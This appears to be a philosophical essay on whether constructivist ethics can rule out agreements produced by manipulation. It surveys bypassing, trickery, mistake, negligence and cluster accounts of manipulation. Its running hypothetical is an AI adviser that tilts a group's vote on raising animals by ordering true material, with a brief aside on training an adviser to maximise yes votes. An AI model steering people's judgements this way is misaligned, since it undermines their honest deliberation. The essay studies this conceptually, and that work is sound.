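The bypassing account is supposed to cover only some of the influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion, and its defenders disagree about which. Counting all of it as manipulation would be simpler, and *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes this as the usual scheme in bioethics, but then a friendly smile would count as manipulation.

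### Messages that never reach deliberation

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised a cinema's sales of food and drink by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the screen. Each message appeared for a thirtieth of a second, every five seconds, during the film *Picnic*. The study was a hoax, but countries including Australia, Britain and the United States still banned subliminal advertising within a few years. Later research on subliminal messages has had mixed results.

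The philosopher Eric Cave tells this story in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*. If the messages had worked as Vicary described, they would have been a clear case of bypassing reason, because a viewer would have left wanting a Coke and nothing she believed about Coke would have explained why.

On Cave's definition, a person has a motive rationally if she has it in response to beliefs that would, if true, give her reasons to have it. The beliefs may be false and the reasons poor. Someone bypasses her rationality when he changes her motives by means that prevent her from changing them on the basis of such beliefs. Cave's main example is a pickup artist who uses hypnosis and conditioning on an uninterested waitress. He gets her to remember feeling attracted to other people, then ties those feelings to his own gestures and touches. He never gives her a belief about himself, true or false,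 that would count in his favour.

Cave's definition is precise because it is narrow, and he acknowledges what it leaves out. Lying to someone does not bypass her rationality in this sense. Neither does encouraging her to give a consideration much more weight than it merits, because she is still responding to apparent reasons. Cave also admits that the definition misses a case he would like to include. Pat has doubts about a partner, Sam, and resolves to abstain from sex for a month to think things over. Sam dislikes the resolution and sets out to charm Pat one evening, and Pat's desire overwhelms the resolution. Sam has only strengthened a desire Pat already had, so by Cave's definition Sam has not bypassed Pat's reason, although most people would say Sam had.

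We could widen the account to include appeals to unconscious motives, which Cave discusses in other work, though he does not claim that all manipulation takes this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the account would still be too narrow to count any of Irving's ten tactics as manipulation. When Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty, she thinks about what to do, and the tactic succeeds by affecting what she thinks.

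### Influences and intentions that stay hidden

Perhaps manipulation bypasses only *conscious* reasoning. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Their account covers much that Cave's definition omits, including misdirection, gaslighting and the surgeon's choice between survival rates and death rates.

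The hidden-influence view leaves out nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Jongepier and Klenk add that people complain about obviously manipulative advertisements, and would be misusing the word if manipulation were hidden by definition. Defenders of the view can reply that the open cases are really coercion, or that the manipulator at least meant the influence to stay hidden. Calling a teenager's nagging coercion seems a stretch. In any case, constructivists need to know what spoils an agreement, and relabelling the open cases doesn't help with that. If the adviser openly nagged the hundred people for three weeks until they said yes, they would understand what it was doing, but their agreement would still be worth very little.

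Not every hidden influence spoils an agreement, either. Cave concedes that families and surroundings impose motives on all of us long before we can reflect on them. He replies that planned changes differ morally from unplanned ones, as a planned drowning differs from an accidental one. That is reasonable as a point about blame. But a child who absorbs her parents' attitude to animals has reflected on it equally little whether or not they meant to pass it on, so a constructivist can't tell from his reply which of the two attitudes may count.

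People can also notice an influence but mistake its purpose. Othello knows that Iago is advising him, but not that Iago wants to destroy him. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This mistake is still related to bypassing reason, because people who misread an intention may never ask whether they should resist the influence.

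The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples in which the intention is plain. Everyone knows that a teenager who nags for a new phone wants the phone, and that adolescents who press a friend to smoke want him to smoke. Whitfield, in *On the concept of political manipulation*, proposes a weaker condition: the manipulator's methods make his intentions obscure and deniable. This condition fits politics well. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that dogwhistles (phrases with a second meaning for part of the audience), racial figleaves (remarks that give cover to a racist statement) and generic stereotypes are all deniable, and that deniability has helped manipulative political speech to spread. Whitfield's condition fits nagging much less well, because the teenager's nagging would work just as well if nobody could deny its purpose.

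It is also odd for a constructivist to care about hidden intentions. Suppose two advisers give two groups the same material in the same order. The first adviser's owner wants the group to say yes and conceals this, while the second's owner thinks this order is the clearest. Both groups reason in the same way and reach the same verdict. If a hidden intention invalidates an agreement, only the second group's verdict counts. It makes sense to blame only the first owner, but it is harder to see why only the second group's verdict should make an act right.

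Influence may also have no intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a website's users and keeps whatever gets more of them to vote for a certain candidate or buy a certain product. It could easily end up with methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation, "manipulation-like" influence or something else. An adviser that arrived at the order in history A by trial and error would raise the same question, and on the hidden-intention view the answer would depend on what its makers intended.

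Both tests also treat histories A and B alike. If the adviser conceals what it is doing, both fail. Both pass if it announces at the start that it will begin with the herders because people who hear the material in that order tend to say yes, or with the slaughterhouse because people who hear it in that order tend to say no. The announcement may put some people on their guard, but you can know that a vivid week in the slaughterhouse will affect you without knowing how much of the effect to discount.

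### Which feelings count as reasons?

A much looser version of the account does not require anything to be hidden or unconscious. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Taken as a definition, this could mean that manipulation brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. Guilt trips, nagging, charm and peer pressure would then all count.

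If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, many things that seem harmless would also count as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs aren't obviously manipulative, even when they show smokers nothing new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks you to imagine being on the receiving end of what you are about to do, and moral argument would be much poorer without such appeals. People also dress up for job interviews, although a good suit is little evidence of what they are usually like.

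We could say that these influences are manipulative but innocent. Then we would need to know what separates innocent manipulation from the other kind, which is no easier than the original question. Or we could take a broader view of reason, on which a feeling can be a rational response to something. This is plausible. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of anger at an injustice, and few people would admire someone who learned of a massacre and felt nothing. But not every feeling is a rational response, so we would have to decide which emotional appeals engage reason and which bypass it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that is close to the question that the idea of bypassing was meant to answer.

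A strict definition of "bypassing" wrongly excludes guilt trips and nagging from manipulation, while a loose one wrongly includes health warnings and appeals to the Golden Rule. A broad idea of reason can fix the loose definition, but only if it is combined with a view about which feelings are appropriate.

This difficulty already arose for the hundred people over guilt about bacon. Suppose the adviser asks them to imagine being a hen in a crowded shed. This is an ordinary use of the Golden Rule if hens matter morally much as people do, but if hens matter very little, it is more like asking someone to imagine being a carrot. Nobody can tell which it is by studying the people's psychology more closely, because their minds may be doing the same thing in both cases.

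### Jones quotes Scripture

Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against an assumption that all these versions share, that manipulation and the proper use of reason exclude each other. In his main example, Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and the Bible, but he wins votes by quoting Scripture at his public appearances. Jones seems to have manipulated these voters, yet he has not bypassed their reason. They hear the quotations, infer that he is like them, and take this as a reason to vote for him, which is sensible given what they believe and value. Jones is counting on them to draw that inference, and he would have no reason to quote Scripture if he thought they couldn't.

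The natural reply is that Jones *subverts* the voters' reason, even if he does not bypass it. Gorin goes through what this might mean.

Bypassing reason might mean putting people into a state of mind in which they can't reason properly. Officials who want more power do this when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. A man does it when he gets out of an evening at the theatre by triggering his companion's compulsion to go back and check the stove. But manipulators can also exploit a weakness that is already there. Ms. Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile and doesn't intend to provide. To avoid an argument, he tells her the treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate, and she decides against it, though he has not put her into any unusual state of mind.

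Subverting reason might instead mean preventing it from serving its function of helping people achieve their own ends given their own beliefs and values. This definition covers Ms. Jackson, who wants anything that might extend her life, but not Jacques, who believes in God and also believes that without God he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, intending that Jacques take his own life. Jacques reasons carefully from his own beliefs throughout, and he kills himself.

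Or perhaps reason is meant to guide people towards what they actually have reason to do, whatever they believe. On this view, James does subvert Jacques's reason if Jacques was wrong about what would follow from God's absence. Against this version, Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie. To win your trust, he first spends two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You had good reason for everything you did on his advice, but if you read about the plan in his diary, you would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

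Gorin's other example is a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. On every other issue she adopts the most popular position and argues for it well. After she wins, she pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular positions were also correct. He has since proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

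These cases are convincing objections to a definition of manipulation. But a constructivist only needs an entry condition that excludes whatever spoils an agreement, not a definition that fits every use of the word. She could require that people be informed and that nothing bypass their reason, without mentioning manipulation. Jones's voters fail this test because they have a false belief about his faith. Green's voters fail it because they don't know what she mainly wants to do in office. The victim of the undelivered lie passes, which seems acceptable. He was manipulated, but the advice was good and he assessed it properly, so the manipulation didn't make his conclusions any worse.

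Ms. Jackson's case is the difficult one. Her doctor told her the truth, and she understood it and thought about it, so she meets both conditions, yet her decision still seems defective. In Histories A and B, too, every statement is true and the arrangement tips the result. We can say what went wrong for Ms. Jackson because we know from her settled wish to try anything what she would have chosen if the wording had made no difference. A Humean might similarly say that the adviser subverted the hundred people's reason in whichever history led them away from what their own values implied. But for a Humean, what their values imply about raising animals for food is the same as what they have reason to do. We would need to answer the moral question before we could say which history had subverted anyone's reason, so this version fails Wright's independence condition. The version that appeals to what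 there really is reason to do fails it more obviously.

### Does manipulation leave choice intact?

Many people who define manipulation as bypassing reason do so because they think it is wrong to interfere with autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two claims.

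Buss argues that manipulation does not deprive people of choice. Iago needs Othello to make up his own mind, and most manipulators likewise rely on their targets to choose. If the target still chooses, Buss says, the manipulator has not undermined the target's autonomy.

Buss also claims that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulative influence, because much of it is harmless and some of it is valuable. Her main example is falling in love. Cave quotes her description of how we hide our "warts" early on and become far more interested in someone's stories about an eccentric uncle and his talking parrot than we will ever be again. Most of us would do badly if we tried to win love by arguing that we are suitable, and new love is usually too fragile to survive complete frankness.

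Buss's critics can answer the point about choice with a more demanding idea of autonomy. People who choose on false information, or under pressure short of coercion, still choose, but they are less able to achieve the ends they have set themselves. The critics can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would welcome in love is not the wrongful kind. Cave replies instead that the important thing is to avoid undermining people's capacity to add to, drop, reorder, revise or keep their motives after reflecting on them. Pretending to be fascinated by the parrot leaves this capacity intact, because it gives the other person an apparent reason to like you, which she can reflect on.

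Cave's reply defends courtship, but it would also defend Jones and any liar who gives people apparent reasons. The more demanding idea of autonomy is more useful to a constructivist but less settled. According to *Personal Autonomy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have been unable to agree on how certain influences prevent people from governing themselves.

Judging influence by its effect on autonomy can also give the wrong answer. Suppose Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to have supported her autonomy more than he undermined it, although it would have been better to help her in some other way.

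Buss's point about choice is a problem for constructivists even if she is wrong about autonomy. The hundred people in history A did choose, since they listened for weeks, argued, changed their minds and voted, and nobody removed any option. If an agreement only has to come from people who made up their own minds, both histories qualify. To exclude either one, a constructivist has to say that the people made up their minds *badly*, which requires some standard for doing it well.

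Such a standard might come from a principle that all sides already accept. Cave notes that John Stuart Mill, the contractarian David Gauthier and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard each defend something like his principle about motives. But he offers this only to show that the principle is rationally defensible, and his intended audience is university-educated people in large Western democracies. A thoroughgoing constructivist who relied on that audience's approval would again be using agreement to choose the standard, and would have to explain what had influenced the audience.

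### A thin idea of bypassing and a thick one

Jongepier and Klenk ask whether "manipulation" is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. "Kind" is thick because calling someone kind means both that they are caring and helpful and that this is good. We can ask the same question about "bypassing reason", which often includes an evaluation even though it sounds like a plain description.

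Cave's definition is about as thin a version of the idea as possible. A psychologist could apply it without any view about animals, and it passes Wright's tests of independence and substantiality, as the rule against ordering material for effect did. Unlike that rule, it also explains what is wrong with the influences it excludes. It rules out hypnosis, conditioning and the drug in the water supply because the people's approval was never a response to anything they took to be a reason.

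But under the thin idea, neither history involves bypassing reason. The hundred people were moved only by true statements about farms, herders or hens, and they responded to those statements as reasons. At worst, the adviser encouraged them to give some considerations more weight than they merited, and Cave says explicitly that this is not bypassing. So a constructivist who adopts the thin idea must still accept both verdicts.

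A thick idea of bypassing would include influence that makes people give something too much weight. We could then say that the adviser in history A bypassed people's judgement by making them give too much weight to the herders. But to say this, we need to know how much weight the herders should have in a decision about whether people may raise animals for food, and that is a substantial part of the moral question.

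A compromise rule, such as requiring the adviser to give each side equal time, is easy to audit however "equal" is defined, but each definition assumes something about what matters. If it means equal time for the case in favour and the case against, the herders get half of the three weeks. If it means time in proportion to the number of animals involved, and most of the animals live in crowded sheds, the herders may get an afternoon. If it means time in proportion to the number of people whose way of life is at stake, the hens are not counted.

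Restricted constructivists can accept a thick idea more easily than others, because they already take some truths about reasons as given. Scanlon could say that certain considerations bear on how we treat animals, and that an influence bypasses reason when it makes people insensitive to them. But if he takes as given only that an animal's pain is relevant, he can rule out an adviser that conceals the slaughterhouse altogether, but not the one in history A, which eventually mentions it. If he also takes as given how much the pain matters compared with a family's livelihood, he can separate the two histories, but he has then answered most of the question that the hundred people met to discuss.

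## Is manipulation the inducing of mistakes, or carelessness about reasons?

Some philosophers have dropped the idea that manipulation avoids reason. They accept that Othello and Jones's voters think things through, and ask instead whether an influence makes people think, feel or choose badly. Others ask whether the manipulator cares how his influence works.

### Levers and their ideal settings

In 1996, Robert Noggle published the best-known version of the idea that manipulation is influencing people for the worse. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle thinks of a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator tries to move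 the levers away from these settings. This is called the trickery account. Lying is one kind of trickery, since a liar tricks you into a false belief, but someone can also trick you into feeling guilty over nothing or worrying about the wrong thing.

This account handles emotional appeals better than the bypassing account, as a pair of cases in Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* shows. In one, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong, until she feels so guilty that she gives it back. Barnhill thinks he manipulates her only in the first case. His methods are much the same in both,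 but Janice has something to feel guilty about only in the second.

Claudia Mills defends a narrower version, in which manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that people who bake cookies before showing their house to buyers are manipulating them, although the smell isn't a reason in disguise. (A bakery that puts its cookies by an open window isn't manipulating anyone, because a good smell is a perfectly sensible motive for buying a cookie.)

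Noggle's account also suggests why manipulation spoils an agreement. If people agree only because someone has led them into a mistake, their agreement plausibly shouldn't count. Critics complain that this misses the sense of violation that victims often feel. That is a fair complaint about what makes manipulation wrong, but a constructivist needs to know what is wrong with the verdict people reach, and Noggle's account gives a good answer, which is that the verdict rests on a mistake.

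But we can tell Janice's two weekends apart only because we already know that embezzling is wrong and going on holiday isn't.

### Nagging and weakness of will

Defining manipulation as trickery doesn't account for nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail, which can work without putting anything false or inappropriate into the target's head. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced he needs it, and he could say no, but that would be awkward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss such pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Others define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

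Noggle argues in a 2025 book that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, a view he calls the Mistake Account. Trickery produces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. A mother makes this second kind of mistake if she buys her son a phone while still thinking he is too young for one.

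I'm not sure that pressure always works this way. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat his lunch or he will hurt himself. It also describes Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in so that he can keep a cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. Klenk uses these cases against the trickery account, but they seem awkward for the Mistake Account too. Once Mark has made his threat, Carola may think it best to eat the lunch, and Taylor may have correctly concluded that keeping the room is worth the drinking.

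Still, akrasia is a convenient standard for constructivists, because to apply it we compare a person's choice with her own judgement, not with the moral facts. Suppose the adviser nags the hundred people until 90 say yes, and in a secret ballot a month later most of them say they had thought all along that the answer was no. We can discard the first vote without having an opinion about animals.

But a constructivist has little interest in votes that people don't believe in. The harder case is nagging that changes what people think. Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can wear down a target's resistance until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. If those values are still intact, we can ask her again once she has rested. But if three weeks of nagging have changed her values, her new choice fits her new judgement and so isn't akratic.

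### Which mistakes can a constructivist use?

Whether the Mistake Account can supply an entry condition depends on the kind of mistake. The adviser might cause any of these:

| Mistake | Example | What makes it a mistake | Available before anyone agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Thinking that pigs feel no pain | The facts about pigs | Yes |
| Invalid inference | Taking a correlation for a cause | Logic and statistics | Yes |
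| Akratic choice | Voting yes to stop the nagging | The voter's own judgement | Yes |
| Inapt guilt | Feeling guilty about harmless bacon | Whether eating bacon is wrong | No |
| Misplaced emphasis | Dwelling on the herders too much | How much herders and hens matter | No |

The false belief condemns history C, as it did under Rawls's condition of true information. (A thoroughgoing constructivist owes some account of why people *ought* to believe what is true and reason validly. But whether a belief is false or an argument invalid doesn't depend on anyone's ethics.)

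Non-moral mistakes can account for more manipulation than it may seem. After the three weeks, we could test whether the group in history A knows what share of hens live on small farms, how long hens live, and what the herders would do for a living if they had to stop. If people think most hens live on small farms because they heard so much about small farms, the adviser has given them a false belief without saying anything false. I suspect a test like this would catch much of what is wrong with slanted presentations in real life.

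But suppose that the groups in histories A and B both have their facts right. They believe the same things about hens and herders, yet 90% of one group says yes and 90% of the other says no. They differ only in how much the facts move them. To say that one group has made a mistake, we need to know how much the facts *ought* to move them. For a constructivist this is circular, for the same reason that it was circular to ask whether the group's guilt about bacon was appropriate.

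It might be a mistake to be swayed by order at all, whichever order it is. Similarly, Noggle counts it as trickery when a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level and customers choose it for that reason, because the salad's position doesn't bear on what to eat. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, replies that there is nothing substandard about taking the salad in front of you, because nobody can attend to everything and a person with a short lunch break does well to pick something good enough.

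Cohen seems right about lunch, but the hundred people have weeks to make a more important decision, so it is reasonable to expect them to resist the effects of order more than a hungry customer does. Even so, if being swayed by order is a mistake, both groups have made it. A constructivist would then have grounds for rejecting both verdicts, but still wouldn't know how a group that had corrected the mistake would vote.

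### Reasons instead of mistakes

Several philosophers describe the damage manipulation does in terms of reasons. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. On his view, the target may do what she has no reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. An example of the second might be someone who votes against raising animals because the slaughterhouse smelled bad rather than because of what happens there.

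Gorin's version is the most detailed. According to Cohen, it requires a deliberate, non-coercive influence that meets at least one of four conditions:

- The manipulator believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do the thing.
- The manipulator believes that the target has sufficient reason, but isn't motivated by it.
- The target's reason does motivate the manipulator, who nevertheless gets the target to act on a different one.
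- The manipulator uses a means, such as framing or background music, that doesn't reliably track reasons.

Cohen objects that the last condition would make a manipulator of anyone who gives a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic problem. There are many notions of a reason (objective, subjective, moral, prudential and so on), and these accounts are hard to assess until someone says which kind of reason manipulators interfere with. A realist can pick objective moral reasons. A restricted constructivist like Scanlon can too, though he faces the same difficulty with histories A and B as he did with the thick idea of bypassing. A thoroughgoing constructivist can't pick them, because there are no moral reasons until the construction has produced them.

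Subjective reasons, which depend on what the target believes and values, look more promising, especially to a Humean. But Werner points out that if the target's own ideals set the standard, we can't object to someone who exploits a flaw in those ideals. A woman who believes she ought to feel guilty whenever anyone is disappointed in her is easy to manipulate, but the guilt is always appropriate by her own standards.

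### The sincere fanatic

Noggle's original paper instead measured mistakes by the influencer's own standards. An influencer manipulates someone if he intentionally moves her away from what *he* considers ideal for her. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for every emotion, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He also rejected the target's ideals as the standard, because an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. Using the influencer's ideals also makes manipulation resemble lying, which on Noggle's view depends on what the speaker believes and not on what is true.

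This would let the constructivist avoid the circularity. We can investigate what the adviser's owner believes about hens without knowing whether hens matter, because his belief is a fact about his psychology. He has manipulated the group if he thinks the hens' suffering is the most important consideration and has the adviser dwell on the herders anyway, but not if he really thinks the herders matter most.

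Noggle accepts that, on his view, a racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively if he honestly believes that his listeners ought to feel it. This can be defended as a claim about blame, because the racist isn't trying to lead anyone astray, but it is hard to accept as a rule about which agreements make acts right. Suppose the adviser's owner believes that animals are worthless, and arranges the three weeks so that nobody will feel anything for them. He believes he is improving people's emotions, so under this rule their agreement counts. If a lobbyist who privately pities the hens arranged the same three weeks for a fee, the agreement would not count. A constructivist who adopted this rule would therefore have to say that sincere fanatics can make an act right by methods that would fail if a cynic used them.

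The rule also excludes agreements that seem good. Werner imagines a racist school principal who believes a student from an oppressed group ought to remain fearful and uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, he treats her with respect and helps her learn. He has moved her away from what he considers ideal for her, so on Noggle's criterion he has manipulated her. Likewise, if out of habit the owner who thinks animals worthless let his adviser give a fair presentation, the rule would void the group's verdict.

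Barnhill tries to improve the criterion by adding that the target must fall short in a way that is typically, or in this case probably, against her own interests. For example, she imagines a George W. Bush whose political adviser tells him that invading a country would help him win re-election. Bush is far too selfish in acting on this advice, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has informed him, not manipulated him. This may well be how people use the word, but selfishness is one of the main things that can go wrong when people reflect on ethics. If the AI adviser spent three weeks encouraging the group's desire for cheap bacon, Barnhill's amendment might well imply that it hadn't manipulated them, yet their agreement would still be suspect.

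Noggle later proposed using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should nudge their patients. The question of whether an agreement counts seems closer to a policy question, because the answer affects everyone and doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves blame. If so, the constructivist needs objective standards again.

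### Caring whether people see reasons

Klenk thinks that we should stop asking what manipulators are trying to do to their targets and look at what they fail to care about. On his view manipulation is negligent influence. The manipulator picks a method because it works, not because it helps the other person to see reasons. More precisely, an influencer avoids manipulating someone only if two conditionals hold:

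- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have used another.
- If the influencer uses a method, it does reveal reasons to the person.

Klenk uses "revealing reasons" to mean making people more likely to do what reasons support *because* they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can.

This view covers cases that involve no mistake. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician makes sexist comments because he expects his opponents' angry protests to rally his own supporters. The opponents are right to be angry, so he hasn't given them a faulty emotion, but he has manipulated them. The view also covers pressure, since Mark doesn't care whether Carola sees any merit in his cooking. And the view isn't too demanding. A company that puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine doesn't have to care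 about its readers' lives to avoid manipulating them, as long as it chose the poster to inform them.

I find this more convincing than the trickery account as a theory of manipulation, but it has two problems as an entry condition, one for each conditional.

The second conditional concerns what the method does, so it brings the moral question back. A week in the slaughterhouse reveals reasons against raising animals for food if the suffering of hens is such a reason, and otherwise only produces a strong feeling. Taken literally, the conditional also seems too strict, because a careful adviser who chose a bad method by accident would violate it, and most people would call that a blunder, not manipulation.

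The first conditional, which is about the influencer's care, needs no moral facts if we read "reasons" as "what the influencer takes to be reasons". But then we learn very little from it about the agreement, because a careful teacher can confuse a class and a careless one can happen to explain everything well. A realist could reply that careful influence at least tends to lead people towards the truth, so care is evidence that a verdict is right. A constructivist can say this about facts concerning pigs, but not about morality, because for them there is no moral truth prior to the agreement for careful influence to lead people towards.

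### Does manipulation need intent?

This matters more when the influencer is a machine, because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, intentions or cares. Even among people, manipulation may need less intent than the trickery account suggests. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it, even if you are unaware of that aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

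The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possibilities for AI systems. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it does, so these systems don't manipulate. We could also blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) argues that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions.

Constructivists don't have to settle how to use the word "manipulation", but they need a test that applies to machines. The influencer's own standard is a poor test. If the adviser has no view about what is ideal for the hundred people, nothing it does to them can count as leading them away from its ideal. We could use its owner's standard instead, but the owner may never have formed a view about hens.

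Klenk's first conditional is easier to adapt to the adviser. Klenk points out that conditionals like this suit causal modelling, so we could ask what the adviser's training would have selected instead of what the adviser cares about. Suppose that developers train one adviser to maximise yes votes and another to maximise people's scores on the factual test. The first would keep an order that confused people as long as they said yes, while the second would drop it. Researchers could check this by experiment without deciding whether either machine cares about anything.

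This seems a useful test for designers, but it doesn't separate histories A and B. If both orders produce perfect scores, training on scores won't favor either. The adviser might settle on putting the herders first because of some accident early in training, and the group would then say yes. The verdict would depend on that accident even though nobody had been careless about whether people understood the facts. The developers could add marks for appreciating the moral reasons on each side, but whoever writes the marking scheme would then have to decide how much each reason weighs.

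### A concept with no sharp boundary

Cohen thinks the search for a definition has failed for a deeper reason. He offers cases of manipulation in which nobody makes a mistake. Gabby is indifferent between two options, A and D, and Daphne badly wants her to choose D. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then to move to C, and finally to D, with reasonable arguments at each step. Daphne has manoeuvred Gabby like a pawn, even though Gabby never reasons badly and ends up with something she was happy to choose in the first place.

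Cohen also argues that we can't apply the existing definitions without already understanding manipulation. Suppose David tells Dina, truthfully, that a party will be full of people who could help her career. He really wants her to go because she may bring a friend he is interested in. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked David whether she should go, but thinks David manipulated her if he approached her, knowing that she was interested in *him*. Nothing in Gorin's four conditions indicates that it matters who started the conversation.

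Cohen, in *Manipulation* (2025), therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a set of typical features, none of them necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects on the target, departing from what people would expect in the situation, and intending to operate the person like a mechanism. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many come in degrees, so there is no clear line between manipulation and other influence.

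I think this may well be true of the ordinary concept. The vagueness is usually harmless, since we can just say that someone was a bit manipulative. But an agreement either counts or doesn't, and if agreement makes acts right, what is right depends on where we draw the line. Suppose we score each of the six features from 0 to 1, and the adviser's total is 3. If a score of 4 or more invalidates an agreement, the group's agreement counts and people may raise animals for food. If 2.5 is enough, the agreement doesn't settle whether they may. The law also draws lines through matters of degree, as when it makes people adults at 18, but we don't think a person's maturity depends on where the law draws that line, as rightness would on the constructivist view.

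A constructivist could accept that rightness itself is vague, and that some moral questions have no definite answer because the agreement about them was somewhat manipulated. This is less strange than it sounds, since many people already think some moral questions lack definite answers. It becomes uncomfortable if nearly every agreement is a borderline case of manipulation, which seems likely when everyone reflects with the help of a persuasive adviser.

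The feature about expectations also makes arranging material for effect count as less manipulative the more routinely AI advisers do it. Permitting all the usual influences raises the same problem.

Other philosophers doubt that we need a definition at all. Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether that feature is a problem. This seems good advice for constructivists, who could list disqualifying features, beginning with false beliefs and invalid inferences, without using the word "manipulation". They would still have to defend each feature, and the features that separate history A from history B would be the hardest to defend.

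### Other people's rights

Sophie Gibert, in a 2023 paper, also thinks we can answer the important moral questions without defining manipulation. On her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. Her critics ask whether every wrongful case infringes a right, and whether we have independent grounds for believing in the rights her view would need.

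If Gibert is correct, a constructivist might hope to replace the ban on manipulation with a list of rights. A right not to be lied to would exclude history C. Histories A and B are harder to exclude, because it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to hear about the slaughterhouse first. If the adviser promised to be impartial, the group has a right to impartiality, but we then have to decide what impartiality between herders and hens would be. An adviser that made no such promise could use the same order without infringing that right.

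The rights also need a source. A restricted constructivist can take some of them as given, but a thoroughgoing constructivist has to construct them, and so faces the same circularity as with a ban on manipulation.

Even a complete list of rights might not do what the constructivist needs, because people can waive many of their rights. Suppose the hundred people, properly informed and under no pressure, sign a form that allows the adviser to use any method on them, including hypnosis. The adviser hypnotises them, and 90 come out believing that people may raise animals for food. Their permission may mean that nobody has wronged them, but it doesn't turn the resulting belief into a considered judgement about animals. Their agreement can no more make raising animals for food right than it could have if they had never signed.

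## Can what people would endorse under good conditions settle the matter?

A judgement produced by hypnosis isn't a considered one, even if the person gave permission beforehand. Approval people would give afterwards seems to matter more, provided they know the relevant facts and have had time to think. If they would still stand by what an adviser led them to believe, it is hard to see what they could complain about. We can apply this test without a list of forbidden methods or a theory of what the adviser intended.

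### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, works out a test of this kind for AI systems. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" with respect to a question if someone has shown her all the available information relevant to it, and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the question is. Information is available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. Tarsney then gives two definitions:

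- A statement deceives someone about a question if it tends to leave her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement manipulates someone who faces a choice if it tends to make her act less like the way she would then endorse.

Under good conditions, a person can endorse an action for her actual self that she wouldn't take in those conditions. Someone who knows little may do well to find out more before acting, and her fully informed self can approve of that without needing to do it.

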